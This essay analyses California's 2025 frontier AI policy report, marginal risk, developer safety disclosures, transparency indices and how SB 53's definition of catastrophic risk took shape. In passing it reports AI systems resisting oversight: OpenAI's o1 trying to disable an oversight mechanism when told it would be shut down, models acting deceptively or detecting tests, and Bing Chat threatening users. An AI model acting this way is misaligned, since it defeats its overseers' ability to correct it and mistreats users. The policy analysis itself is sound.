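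Raising an attacker's chance of solving one problem by ten percentage points raises the chance of a successful attack by less than ten points, because the attacker has to complete every step. If a weapon requires two independent steps, and an attacker using a search engine has a 5% chance of completing each, the chance of completing both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. A model that raises the chance for the first step to 15% raises the total to 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75%, which is three times as high but still low. If the second step needs hands-on skill that the attacker does not have, the total stays at zero. The danger to the public also depends on how many people try and how many would die if one of them succeeded.

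Bommasani and colleagues compared models with earlier technologies such as search engines. If regulators instead compared each new model with the previous one, ten small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single model looking dangerous.

Marginal risk is the right quantity to focus on, but the Working Group acknowledged that the field had no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to human abilities. The group therefore recommended what it called evidence-generating policy: public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harms after release.

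### The capability evidence of June 2025

Most of the Working Group's evidence on growing danger came from the developers themselves, in the safety documents that they publish with new models:

| Developer | Document | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2025 | "Medium" risk in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and the ability of a model to act without human oversight |
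| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | A "substantial probability" that its next model might need stronger safeguards |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | The model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It had added the stronger safeguards as a precaution |

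Each company used its own scale, so OpenAI's "Medium" has no exact equivalent at Anthropic or Google. Anthropic required its stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Google's early warning meant that one of the model's next few revisions might cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more.

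These were mostly warnings about the near future. Even the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 did not follow from a finding that the model was dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". The second "not" is evidently a mistake, and they meant that the company's tests had not ruled out a need for the safeguards, which is a good reason for caution.

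It is also hard to know how far to trust a company's rating of its own product. Safeguards cost money and a high rating can delay a release, so developers have a reason to understate the danger, which makes their warnings more credible. But a company may not mind if its model sounds powerful.

The most striking figure was that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a question-and-answer test by Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues that uses images as well as text. The 94% is the share of experts o3 outscored, not the share of questions it answered correctly.

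This result compares a model with experts, so it does not measure marginal risk, which depends on how novices who have the model compare with novices who do not. A model that outscores virologists might teach novices very well, or it might give correct answers that they could not apply in a laboratory. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that standard measures, such as multiple-choice exams, can be a poor guide to what models do in real use. After this test, though, people could no longer take comfort in the idea that models know too little virology to be of any help.

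On loss of control, the group cited experiments in which models behaved deceptively or detected that they were being tested. It considered this behaviour benign so far but a possible sign of later harm.

### What changed after the March draft

The March draft came out before OpenAI's April document and Anthropic's May one. The Working Group added several paragraphs of new evidence to the final version and wrote that the evidence on weapons of mass destruction and loss of control had grown since March.

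More than 60 people and organisations had commented on the draft, and academia, business and civil society each accounted for at least a quarter of the comments. Some commenters found the idea of evidence-based policy confusing, and others pointed to developments in AI that were missing from the draft.

Readers also disagreed about whether the draft called for action. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told CalMatters that it mainly urged the state to wait and see. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, instead praised the draft in its comments for insisting that evidence-based policy should not be purely reactive and for favouring rules that bring new information to light (CDT, 2025).

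CDT's reading fits the recommendations better, since the Working Group proposed that lawmakers consider disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections without waiting for a disaster. But Stein was mostly worried that the draft would slow down bills on harms that were already well documented. The Working Group's uncertainty about biological weapons was no reason to delay those bills.

The group also changed how it described people who feared the most severe harms. SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025) quotes the draft as calling them "those who speculate about the most extreme risks". The final version calls them "those whose analysis points to the most extreme risks". The new wording is more respectful, but in both versions the group was uncertain whether these people were right, and thought that if they were, the consequences of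 inaction would be extremely serious. Both versions also called the overall evidence "inconclusive".

### The same risks in late 2026

Since then, the evidence on hacking has grown faster than the evidence on biological attacks. An October 2025 update to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons, but described the evidence as "limited and contested". AI systems could already design proteins that bind to human targets far better than natural ones, and they were automating parts of biological research. However, many of the studies had no peer review or independent replication. Models also helped more with some stages of weapons development than with others, which matters a great deal if an attacker has to complete them all.

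In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies had added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 was therefore no longer unusual. Bengio and colleagues also reported that safety testing before release had become less reliable, so a reassuring result was weaker evidence of safety than before.

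AI companies' security teams had now found criminals and government-linked groups using AI tools in real cyberattacks. By November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rated the evidence for cyberattacks and fraud as strong. It still relied mainly on capability tests and expert judgement for catastrophic risks, with little real-world experience to draw on. It also cited an April 2026 statement in which an international group of experts warned that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design was reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

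Ordinary hacking with AI thus now largely belongs in the Working Group's "established" category. Evidence that criminals use AI to break into computers does not show that AI can cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, the level at which SB 1047 would have applied. The shortage of real cases in biology is only mildly reassuring, because biological attacks were also rare before AI.

### Can "evidence-based" policy become a reason to delay?

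*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), published a month before the Working Group's draft, argued that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Developers know the most about their models and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. If lawmakers refuse to require disclosure until someone proves harm, the proof may stay inside the companies. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what went wrong.

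Casper and colleagues also argued that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded, and that record helped engineers discount warnings. They added that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research to delay regulation.

They quoted Newsom's veto message as one of several recent calls for evidence-based policy, alongside Zoe Lofgren's letter against SB 1047. Their criticism applies more to Lofgren than to Newsom, who wrote in the same message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But the bill he vetoed would have required developers to produce some of the evidence he wanted.

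Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to assess risks and document the results. They accepted that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They drew the opposite conclusion about process rules, because governments come to understand the risks through them.

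SB 1047 had a substantive rule, which banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and procedural rules, which required safety protocols, test records, audits and incident reports. On this argument, uncertainty about catastrophic harm might have justified removing the ban, but it was a reason to keep most of the rest of the bill.

Casper and colleagues listed 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of them as of February 2025, a government institute for AI. They responded to the objection that such measures would lead to stricter laws by arguing that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

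However, they dismissed the costs too quickly, calling the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible next to the many large risks of AI. A reporting rule does not remove all those risks, so the cost of the paperwork should be compared with the amount of risk it would reduce, which nobody had measured. There is still a good case for process rules, because most of the measures are cheap and leading developers had already promised to do some of them, but the size of the danger alone does not justify the rules.

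Casper and colleagues criticized *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. Five of its 17 authors, including Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, later helped write the California report. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones unworkably vague and pointed out that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

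Li and Percy Liang were among those five. Li had co-founded the AI company World Labs, and Liang had co-founded Together AI. The California report lists only Stanford as their affiliation, although both disclosed company ties in July 2025, when they and other members of the Working Group again argued for evidence-based policy. The Working Group recommended new disclosure by AI companies, so it should have listed its own members' ties to the industry, though such ties do not refute its arguments.

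The two sides were closer on the main point than the dispute suggests. Bommasani and colleagues cited Casper and colleagues in support of evidence-generating policy, and they recommended transparency measures even where the causal link to a particular harm was uncertain. In July several of them, including all three co-leads, conceded that people had sometimes used the language of evidence-based policy to justify inaction. They argued that governments should respond to gaps in the evidence by requiring or encouraging work to fill them.

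They did not settle how much evidence a state needs before it imposes a substantive rule. One idea they put forward in July was an "if-then" protocol, in which policymakers decide in advance what they will do if a particular kind of evidence appears. People who disagree about when a model will be able to help a novice make a weapon could still agree on what to do once a test shows that it can. The California report's eight principles include no such protocol. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, but the Working Group did not say whether the same uncertainty would justify a state requirement for such safeguards.

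## Why did the report turn to transparency?

The Working Group thought that the evidence on severe AI harm was too limited to settle what developers should have to do, and that much of the missing evidence was held by the companies. So it recommended that California start by requiring them to publish more information. CalMatters had described the March draft as a push for greater transparency, and the final version kept that emphasis.

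### Disclosure as a source of evidence

Outsiders can learn something about a model by using it after its release, but testing does not show how well a company guards its model weights. Without such information, a legislature cannot easily tell whether a stricter law is needed. But it can require disclosure without first determining how dangerous the models are, which partly avoids the evidence dilemma.

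Suppose that three of five leading developers test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and the other two do not. Legislators might never find out unless a rule required disclosure. Once they knew, they could ask the two companies for an explanation or decide that all five should run the tests.

According to Bommasani and colleagues, the government could use the information to check AI products before buying them and to write better rules. It could also enforce those rules more cheaply, since an agency with few staff could concentrate on the developers with the worst practices.

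The group wanted more disclosure about where developers get their data, how they manage risks, how they protect model weights from theft, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. It also wanted the public to know how much time outside evaluators had with a model and whether the developer paid them or limited what they could say. These details matter because a developer could say that independent experts tested its model whether they had two months of unrestricted work or two days under a confidentiality agreement.

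The group argued that most of this information should go to the public because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm. Some of it could instead go to a government agency or a trusted auditor.

Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". Policymakers would draw on developers' expertise, outside researchers could check the developers' claims, and employees who reported problems would have legal protection. The group treated transparency as a means to accountability that is often insufficient. A company can publish an honest account of a badly designed test. Developers also do not fully understand their own models, so they cannot disclose everything about them.

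### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet

The group based much of its case for disclosure on history. In the 1950s, independent researchers found strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The tobacco companies reached the same conclusion in their own research, but they paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain the science was, and one executive wrote, "Doubt is our product".

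The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line on cigarette packs saying that smoking may be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for this mild wording, and against a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Bommasani and colleagues noted that weak federal regulation then overrode stronger state efforts. The point was relevant in June 2025, when Congress was considering its moratorium on state AI laws. In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200–240 billion over the next 25 years.

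The group took this as evidence that companies will hide findings that hurt sales, and that the truth then comes out late, through expensive lawsuits. But the link between smoking and lung cancer was never secret. Independent studies had reported it by 1954, and the US Surgeon General endorsed it in 1964. Disclosure would still have helped, because a company cannot easily dispute a finding that its own published research confirms. The argument for disclosure is in one respect stronger for AI, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, whereas doctors could count deaths among smokers without the manufacturers' help.

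The energy industry is a closer parallel to severe AI harm, because its researchers were predicting damage that had mostly not happened yet. In 1968 a Stanford Research Institute study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuel use, six months after a Stanford engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

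Bommasani and colleagues used the case to argue for independent risk assessment and for taking simulations seriously, but they called the companies' internal evidence "conclusive" in one passage and the predicted consequences "speculative" in another. The lesson is that companies should not lie about what they know if the evidence was conclusive, or that governments should sometimes act on uncertain forecasts if it was speculative. AI raises the second issue, which is harder.

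Academic researchers had reached similar projections, so governments did not depend on ExxonMobil for the basic warning, but they had trouble acting on it. The group cited the Stern Review, a 2006 study for the British government, which estimated that unchecked climate change could cost 5–20% of GDP a year and that cutting emissions would cost about 1%. Bommasani and colleagues offered no comparable estimate for AI.

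Their example from the early internet is about a different problem. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and security flaws spread with it as it grew. By 2002, researchers funded partly by the US defence research agency DARPA were describing a network in which users, governments, internet providers and copyright holders all had interests to defend. By then it was too late to rebuild the foundations. The group put the resulting consumer losses at 0.9–4.1% of US GDP a year. (It also wrote that the flaws cost "millions of dollars annually", which must be a slip, since 1% of US GDP is hundreds of billions.)

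This argument supports building in safety early but gives little support to disclosure. The 1976 warning about insecure operating systems appeared in a computer science journal that anyone could read, yet policymakers did not fix the underlying problem. A disclosure law could fail in the same way if nobody had the power or will to act on the information disclosed.

Bommasani and colleagues also cited the prosecution of Robert Tappan Morris, whose program spread across the internet in 1988, to argue that courts step in when lawmakers have not passed targeted legislation. But the court convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with computer crime.

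The group conceded that its comparisons had limits. It did not claim that AI companies had the same motives as tobacco or oil companies, and it noted that many AI companies had called for transparency and published safety frameworks. It also said that AI developers can test their systems in isolation and have more control over deployment than the internet's designers had.

The report added brief examples of successful regulation, namely pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, but said that AI differs from these too. A state can enforce a building code within its borders, but AI models cross borders easily. A driver can reduce the danger by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society.

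The group did not discuss another difference. Seat belts save more than 8,900 lives a year in the United States because the government required carmakers to install them. Building codes even set the maximum height of a stair. These examples support binding technical standards more than disclosure. The best reason to begin with disclosure for AI is that nobody yet knows which safeguard would work as reliably as a seat belt.

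### How secretive were the developers?

Bommasani and colleagues relied on *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a scorecard by academic researchers, for evidence that developers were disclosing too little. The 14 developers scored an average of 47% for transparency about risks, 31% about mitigations (measures to reduce risks) and 15% about downstream impact (how people use the models, and with what effects). Rishi Bommasani co-led the index and Percy Liang co-authored it, so the Working Group was partly citing its own members' work.

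The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. A developer gets the point if it discloses enough about a particular matter, such as how it tests for risks. A developer that satisfies three of five indicators on a topic scores 60% for that topic. Two researchers score each indicator separately and discuss any disagreement, and the developer can then contest the result.

The scores measure disclosure rather than safety, so a developer could earn a point for admitting that its safeguards worked badly. The overall score also gives the same weight to water consumption during training as to the thresholds at which a developer considers a risk unacceptable. The scores on risks and mitigations are therefore more useful than the total for judging severe harm.

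*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the index, gave developers average scores of 24% on risks and 26% on mitigations. The overall average rose from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and much of that rise followed a change of method. The researchers collected public information themselves in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. As a result, each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

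The next edition came out six months after the California report. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers and found a large overall fall, although two of the three averages that the Working Group had cited went up:

| Average score | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 indicators | 58 | 41 |
| Risks | 47% | 32% |
| Mitigations | 31% | 37% |
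| Downstream impact | 15% | 29% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues made many of the others stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The set of companies changed too. The scores therefore do not prove that developers had become as much more secretive as the 17-point fall suggests, or more open as the higher score for downstream impact suggests.

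Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. Companies can stop disclosing information voluntarily whenever it becomes inconvenient, which is a good reason to make some disclosure compulsory.

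The averages also don't show how widely scores varied between companies. On risks, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic 60% each, Google and Meta 20% each, and xAI zero. Only four of the 13 developers both tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. IBM had the highest overall score, 95, but it said its model had cost only about $10 million to build, a tenth of SB 1047's cost threshold.

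### What the report left out

Bommasani and colleagues did not define catastrophic risk. They used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a sentence about climate change. They also did not define "material risks", which appears three times, always in the opening summary or the note on the report's origins. They set no number of deaths or amount of damage above which a harm would be severe enough for special rules, although SB 1047 had included both a mass-casualty test and a $500 million damage threshold.

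The California Report on Frontier AI Policy did not propose a rule about who should pay when a model causes harm. It endorsed no bill, and mentioned SB 1047 mainly as an example of attempted transparency and of a cost threshold.

It was reasonable for academics to leave the numbers to elected politicians, since no experiment can determine whether 20 deaths or 200 should trigger a special law. But a disclosure law needs some definition of the risks it covers. If California told developers only to explain how they manage "material risks", one company might write about biological weapons and another about biased hiring software. Both could claim to have complied, and readers could not compare their disclosures. Several commenters on the draft complained that it did not define terms such as "harm" and "incident", but the final version left the exact definitions to policymakers.

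The silence on liability also weakened one of the group's arguments. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that companies with good safety practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits by disclosing them and letting others verify them. But they proposed no legal protection for developers that did so, and said the safe harbour they discussed was for outside researchers. Wan and colleagues, who included three members of the Working Group, later thought, however, that companies might say little about risks because disclosure could increase their liability.

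Both effects are plausible. Publishing evidence of a danger may protect a company in court if it has fixed the problem, but helps the people suing it if it has not. That legal risk gives companies a reason to keep quiet, which is another reason for the state not to rely on voluntary disclosure.

### Objections to disclosure

The Working Group summarised the criticisms in the 60 or more submissions on its draft but did not say who made each one or how many people did. It left out the praise "for brevity", so the balance of opinion is unclear. It disagreed with many of the criticisms, but it added a discussion of free speech to the final version and put more emphasis on giving each disclosure a clear purpose.

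Some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which companies and governments produce disclosures in place of real change. Bommasani and colleagues replied that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely because journalists, researchers and civil society can use it. They added that governments should decide in advance how to act on the information. They also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look safer.

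The index only modestly supports that hope. It had ranked companies publicly since 2023, yet in 2025 the five large American developers it scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in one year. Publicity alone seems to be a weak incentive, so the objection is serious unless regulators or courts can act on what companies reveal.

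Another objection is that disclosure rules may violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Bommasani and colleagues answered that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. That standard fits facts such as the amount of training compute or a test score better than it fits a developer's opinion that its model is unlikely to help terrorists. A law would be easier to defend if it required companies to publish their tests and safety policies without telling them what to conclude.

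On trade secrets, the group argued that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that companies could give more sensitive information to the government in confidence. But a regulator may not know what competitors know, and a company has a strong incentive to say that competitors don't have the information.

More generally, Bommasani and colleagues believed that AI companies were not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point beyond which more transparency would require sacrificing something else, such as security or profit. They offered little direct evidence, but the 2025 index later provided some. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, and 13 that OpenAI did not. If Anthropic could reveal that much while competing directly with OpenAI, OpenAI could probably have revealed more without seriously damaging its business.

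Transparency is harder to apply to security risks. The group recommended publishing general information about risks but warning the affected companies about a specific vulnerability before announcing it, as security researchers do with software bugs. This works when someone can fix the flaw. If a tester finds that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and the developer has already released the weights for download, nobody can fix every copy, and publishing the details might mainly help attackers choose a model. Such findings are better suited to confidential reports.

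Defenders of the industry objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil companies, because AI developers voluntarily publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. The objection has some merit. A tobacco company in the 1950s would probably not have published a result like the one OpenAI reported for its o1 model, which tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests in which it was led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal.

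AI companies have commercial reasons to publish selectively, and the public cannot tell which results they have kept back. That is enough to make the case for mandatory disclosure, even if AI companies are not as dishonest as tobacco companies were.

Some commenters doubted that California had the technical expertise to regulate AI. A lack of expertise is a more serious problem for stricter laws than for disclosure, since outside researchers can assess a published safety report even if the state has nobody qualified to do so. It matters more when reports are confidential, because state officials are then among the few people who can read them.

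## How much of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk came from the report?

Hardly any of the definition's wording came from the report. Its basic structure was already in SB 53 on 27 February 2025, nineteen days before the Working Group released the draft report. Legislators later restored some clauses from SB 1047 and changed others while negotiating with the bill's opponents. The report had more influence on the law's opening findings and on how the law uses the definition.

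Many of SB 53's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarise its assessments when it releases a frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. If a danger falls outside the definition, a company can leave it out of all these documents.

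### The enacted definition

In the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

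1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

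Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection simplified this to "more than 50 deaths" in the synopsis of its September analysis, which makes the threshold sound higher than it is. A model evading its developer's control meets the definition only if the incident also threatens harm on this scale.

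The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no minimum probability. Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-10,000 chance that its model will help cause an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is one death (10,000 × 1/10,000), but the attack itself would far exceed the threshold. Two careful companies could disagree about whether such a small chance is material.

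SB 1047 defined critical harms as outcomes and dealt with their probability separately, by requiring developers to avoid an "unreasonable risk" of them. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the benefits of taking it, whereas a risk can be material even if it is well worth taking. SB 53's wording suits a disclosure law, since the public may want to know about a serious risk that a company has decided to accept.

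### The text of 27 February 2025

AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) is a copy of the bill from 5 March. LegiScan's amendment history shows changes on 27 February and then none until 27 March, so the copy must be the February text.

That text already had most of the later definition, under the name "critical risk". It covered any "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing or deploying a foundation model would "result in" a disaster. To count, a disaster had to kill or seriously injure over 100 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come about in one of four ways:

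- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- a model's conduct, with limited human intervention, that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The drafters of SB 53 took three categories of harm from SB 1047: weapons, cyberattacks and unsupervised crime by AI. SB 1047's cyberattack clause covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, while SB 53's February text covered any cyberattack. The drafters also doubled the damage threshold from $500 million to $1 billion, replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number, and dropped the open-ended clause on other grave harms. They left out all of SB 1047's exclusions, including the one for public information.

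Evading control was new to the list. SB 1047 had required developers to report the escape of a model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, but it did not count evasion itself as a critical harm.

The Working Group's draft report of 18 March led to no immediate change in SB 53's definition. The 27 March version of the bill kept the thresholds and the four kinds of harm from February. In its analysis of that version for a hearing on 8 April, the Senate Judiciary Committee explained the definition without connecting it to the draft report.

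The bill's list is similar to the report's main uncertain risks, which were hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The bill's drafters and the Working Group could both have drawn on two earlier documents: SB 1047, which covered weapons and cyberattacks in 2024, and Bengio's international report, which discussed loss of control in January 2025. Members of the Working Group might also have spoken to Wiener's staff over the winter, but shared sources are a simpler explanation, and neither the February text nor the April analysis gives any sign of such contact.

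### What changed by July

By 8 July, three weeks after the final report, the bill had a definition of "catastrophic risk". The new name probably did not come from the Working Group, which had used "catastrophic" only about climate change. LegiScan lists amendments on 23 May, between the 27 March and 8 July versions, so some of the new wording may be older than the final report.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the July text in its analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The thresholds were still 100 people and $1 billion. In February, a developer's activities had to "result in" the harm, but now they only had to "materially contribute" to it. The new phrase is closer to SB 1047, which covered harms that a model had "caused or materially enabled".

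The July text also added "use" to the list of a developer's activities, so that the definition covered dangers from models used inside the company. The addition could reflect the report, which had warned that models might evade oversight during internal testing, but SB 1047 had also included "use".

The report is more likely to have affected the wording of the weapons clause than any other part of the definition. In February the bill referred to the creation and release of a weapon, and in July to "expert-level assistance" in its creation or release. Some of the report's most striking evidence was about expertise, such as o3's result on the virology test. The timing also fits. However, the committee did not credit the report with the phrase, and anyone following the companies' safety documents could have thought of it.

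The origins of the enacted definition are therefore roughly as follows:

| Part of the definition | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | SB 53's February text |
| "Materially contribute" | In the bill by July; close to SB 1047's "materially enabled" |
| More than 50 people | Reduced from 100 between July and September |
| More than $1 billion | February text; SB 1047 had $500 million |
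| Single incident | July text, in a broader form |
| Help with weapons | SB 1047; "expert-level" in the bill by July, possibly because of the report |
| Unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes | SB 1047, narrowed in 2025 |
| Evading control | February text |
| Exclusion for public information | SB 1047; absent in February and July, back by September |
| Exclusion for other software | SB 1047; absent in February and July, back by September |
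| Exclusion for lawful federal activity | Bargaining between July and September |

### The committee's claim about marginal risk

The best evidence that more of the definition came from the report is a passage in the Assembly committee's analyses. The committee quoted the Working Group's advice that policymakers should focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond earlier technologies such as search engines. It then wrote, "To that end, this bill defines 'catastrophic risk'", and gave the definition.

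Taken literally, this means that the bill's drafters wrote the definition to follow the report's advice. That is very unlikely, because most of the definition came before even the draft. The committee also used the same sentence in July and September, although the definition changed a good deal in between. The July definition had no exclusion for public information, so a model that repeated a well-known weapon recipe could have met the test if its help was expert-level and the other conditions held.

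The committee did argue for the connection, writing that each item on the bill's list was a capability that "would have required expert-level knowledge" before frontier models. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, for example, but a frontier model could combine the information and guide the person in making a new pathogen. A large cyberattack once needed a skilled computer scientist, while a model could find the weaknesses and write the malicious code itself.

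This reasonably explains why weapons and cyberattacks are on the list, but it doesn't explain the other items. Theft, extortion and assault have never required expert knowledge. A frontier model adds the possibility that software will commit them without a person in charge, a point the committee also made. Evading control has no real equivalent in a search engine, so frontier models add almost all of that risk.

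A definition can list categories in which AI might add danger without checking whether it adds danger in a particular case. To check that, the definition would have to compare what people could do with the model to what they could do without it. An early version of SB 1047 included a general test of this kind, but SB 53 never did. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2024 analysis of SB 1047 described a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable certain harms "in a way that would be significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model.

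The closest thing to marginal risk in the enacted law is the exclusion for public information, and SB 1047 had a similar exclusion. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from August 2024, explained that this exclusion meant the bill "only includes marginal risks", and not weapon recipes that anyone could easily find on Google. Supporters of regulation were therefore using the concept, and even the term, ten months before the Working Group published its final report.

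When the exclusion returned in September 2025, the Assembly committee listed it among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and did not present it as carrying out the report's advice. The report may still have contributed indirectly. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted the bill to follow the Working Group's findings more closely, and they quoted the report in support of several demands. They could also have used it to argue for this exclusion, but the part of their letter that the committee reproduced doesn't mention the exclusion.

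The new exclusion also uses a different test. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, while SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. If a model combines single steps from ten scientific papers into clear instructions, the developer would have trouble claiming that the instructions were already public in a similar form. But a complete set of instructions in an obscure archive might count as public under SB 53 even if an ordinary person would never find it.

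SB 1047 counted anything other than a covered model as a possible public source, so a developer could have pointed to a small free chatbot that gave the same answer. SB 53 rules out all foundation models as sources, which prevents developers from excusing each new model by pointing to the previous one. This change brings the exclusion closer to the report, which compared AI with earlier technologies. It is the best match between the two, though the committee did not explain it.

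The causal test moved the other way, from "result in" to "materially contribute". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether a malicious person "could have just caused the harm anyway", a question about marginal risk. A court could have read "result in", the wording in the February text of SB 53, the same way. "Materially contribute" is arguably looser, because a model can contribute a good deal to an attack that would have succeeded without it. The change would be strange if the drafters mainly wanted to isolate marginal risk.

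### The report in the findings

The report clearly influenced SB 53's findings, the statements at the start of the law that give the legislature's reasons for it. Findings can help a court interpret unclear wording, but they don't impose duties.

The legislature praised the Working Group for recommending "sound principles" and copied several of them with small changes. The Working Group wrote that targeted interventions should balance the technology's "benefits and material risks". SB 53's findings changed this to "benefits and the potential for material risks". Another finding lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, in the same order as the report.

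The legislature also cited the report, together with testimony at its own hearings, as a sign that AI was becoming capable enough to pose "potential catastrophic risk". It used the report's evidence fairly, though the Working Group had called that evidence inconclusive and had not proposed a threshold for harm.

Wiener did not claim that the definition came from the report. In a press release after the bill passed, his office credited the Working Group's recommendations for the rules on publishing safety protocols, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, but did not list the definition. In his statement in the July committee analysis, he cited the report to show that evidence of severe harm was growing and to support the power to update which developers the bill covered.

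The report probably changed what the definition was for. In February the bill used "critical risk" only in its whistleblower rules, to determine which dangers employees could report without retaliation and which ones a developer's anonymous internal reporting process had to handle. By July, when Wiener expanded the bill using the report's recommendations, the definition also determined what companies had to test for, write about and publish. The Working Group had argued for disclosure without saying which risks companies should disclose, so the bill's drafters adapted a definition they already had.

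### The changes between July and September

The definition changed again before the bill passed. The table compares the 8 July definition with the 5 September definition, which became law.

| Part | July | September | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | Wider |
| Events that count together | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident | Narrower |
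| Cyberattacks | A model conducts or assists in one | A model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
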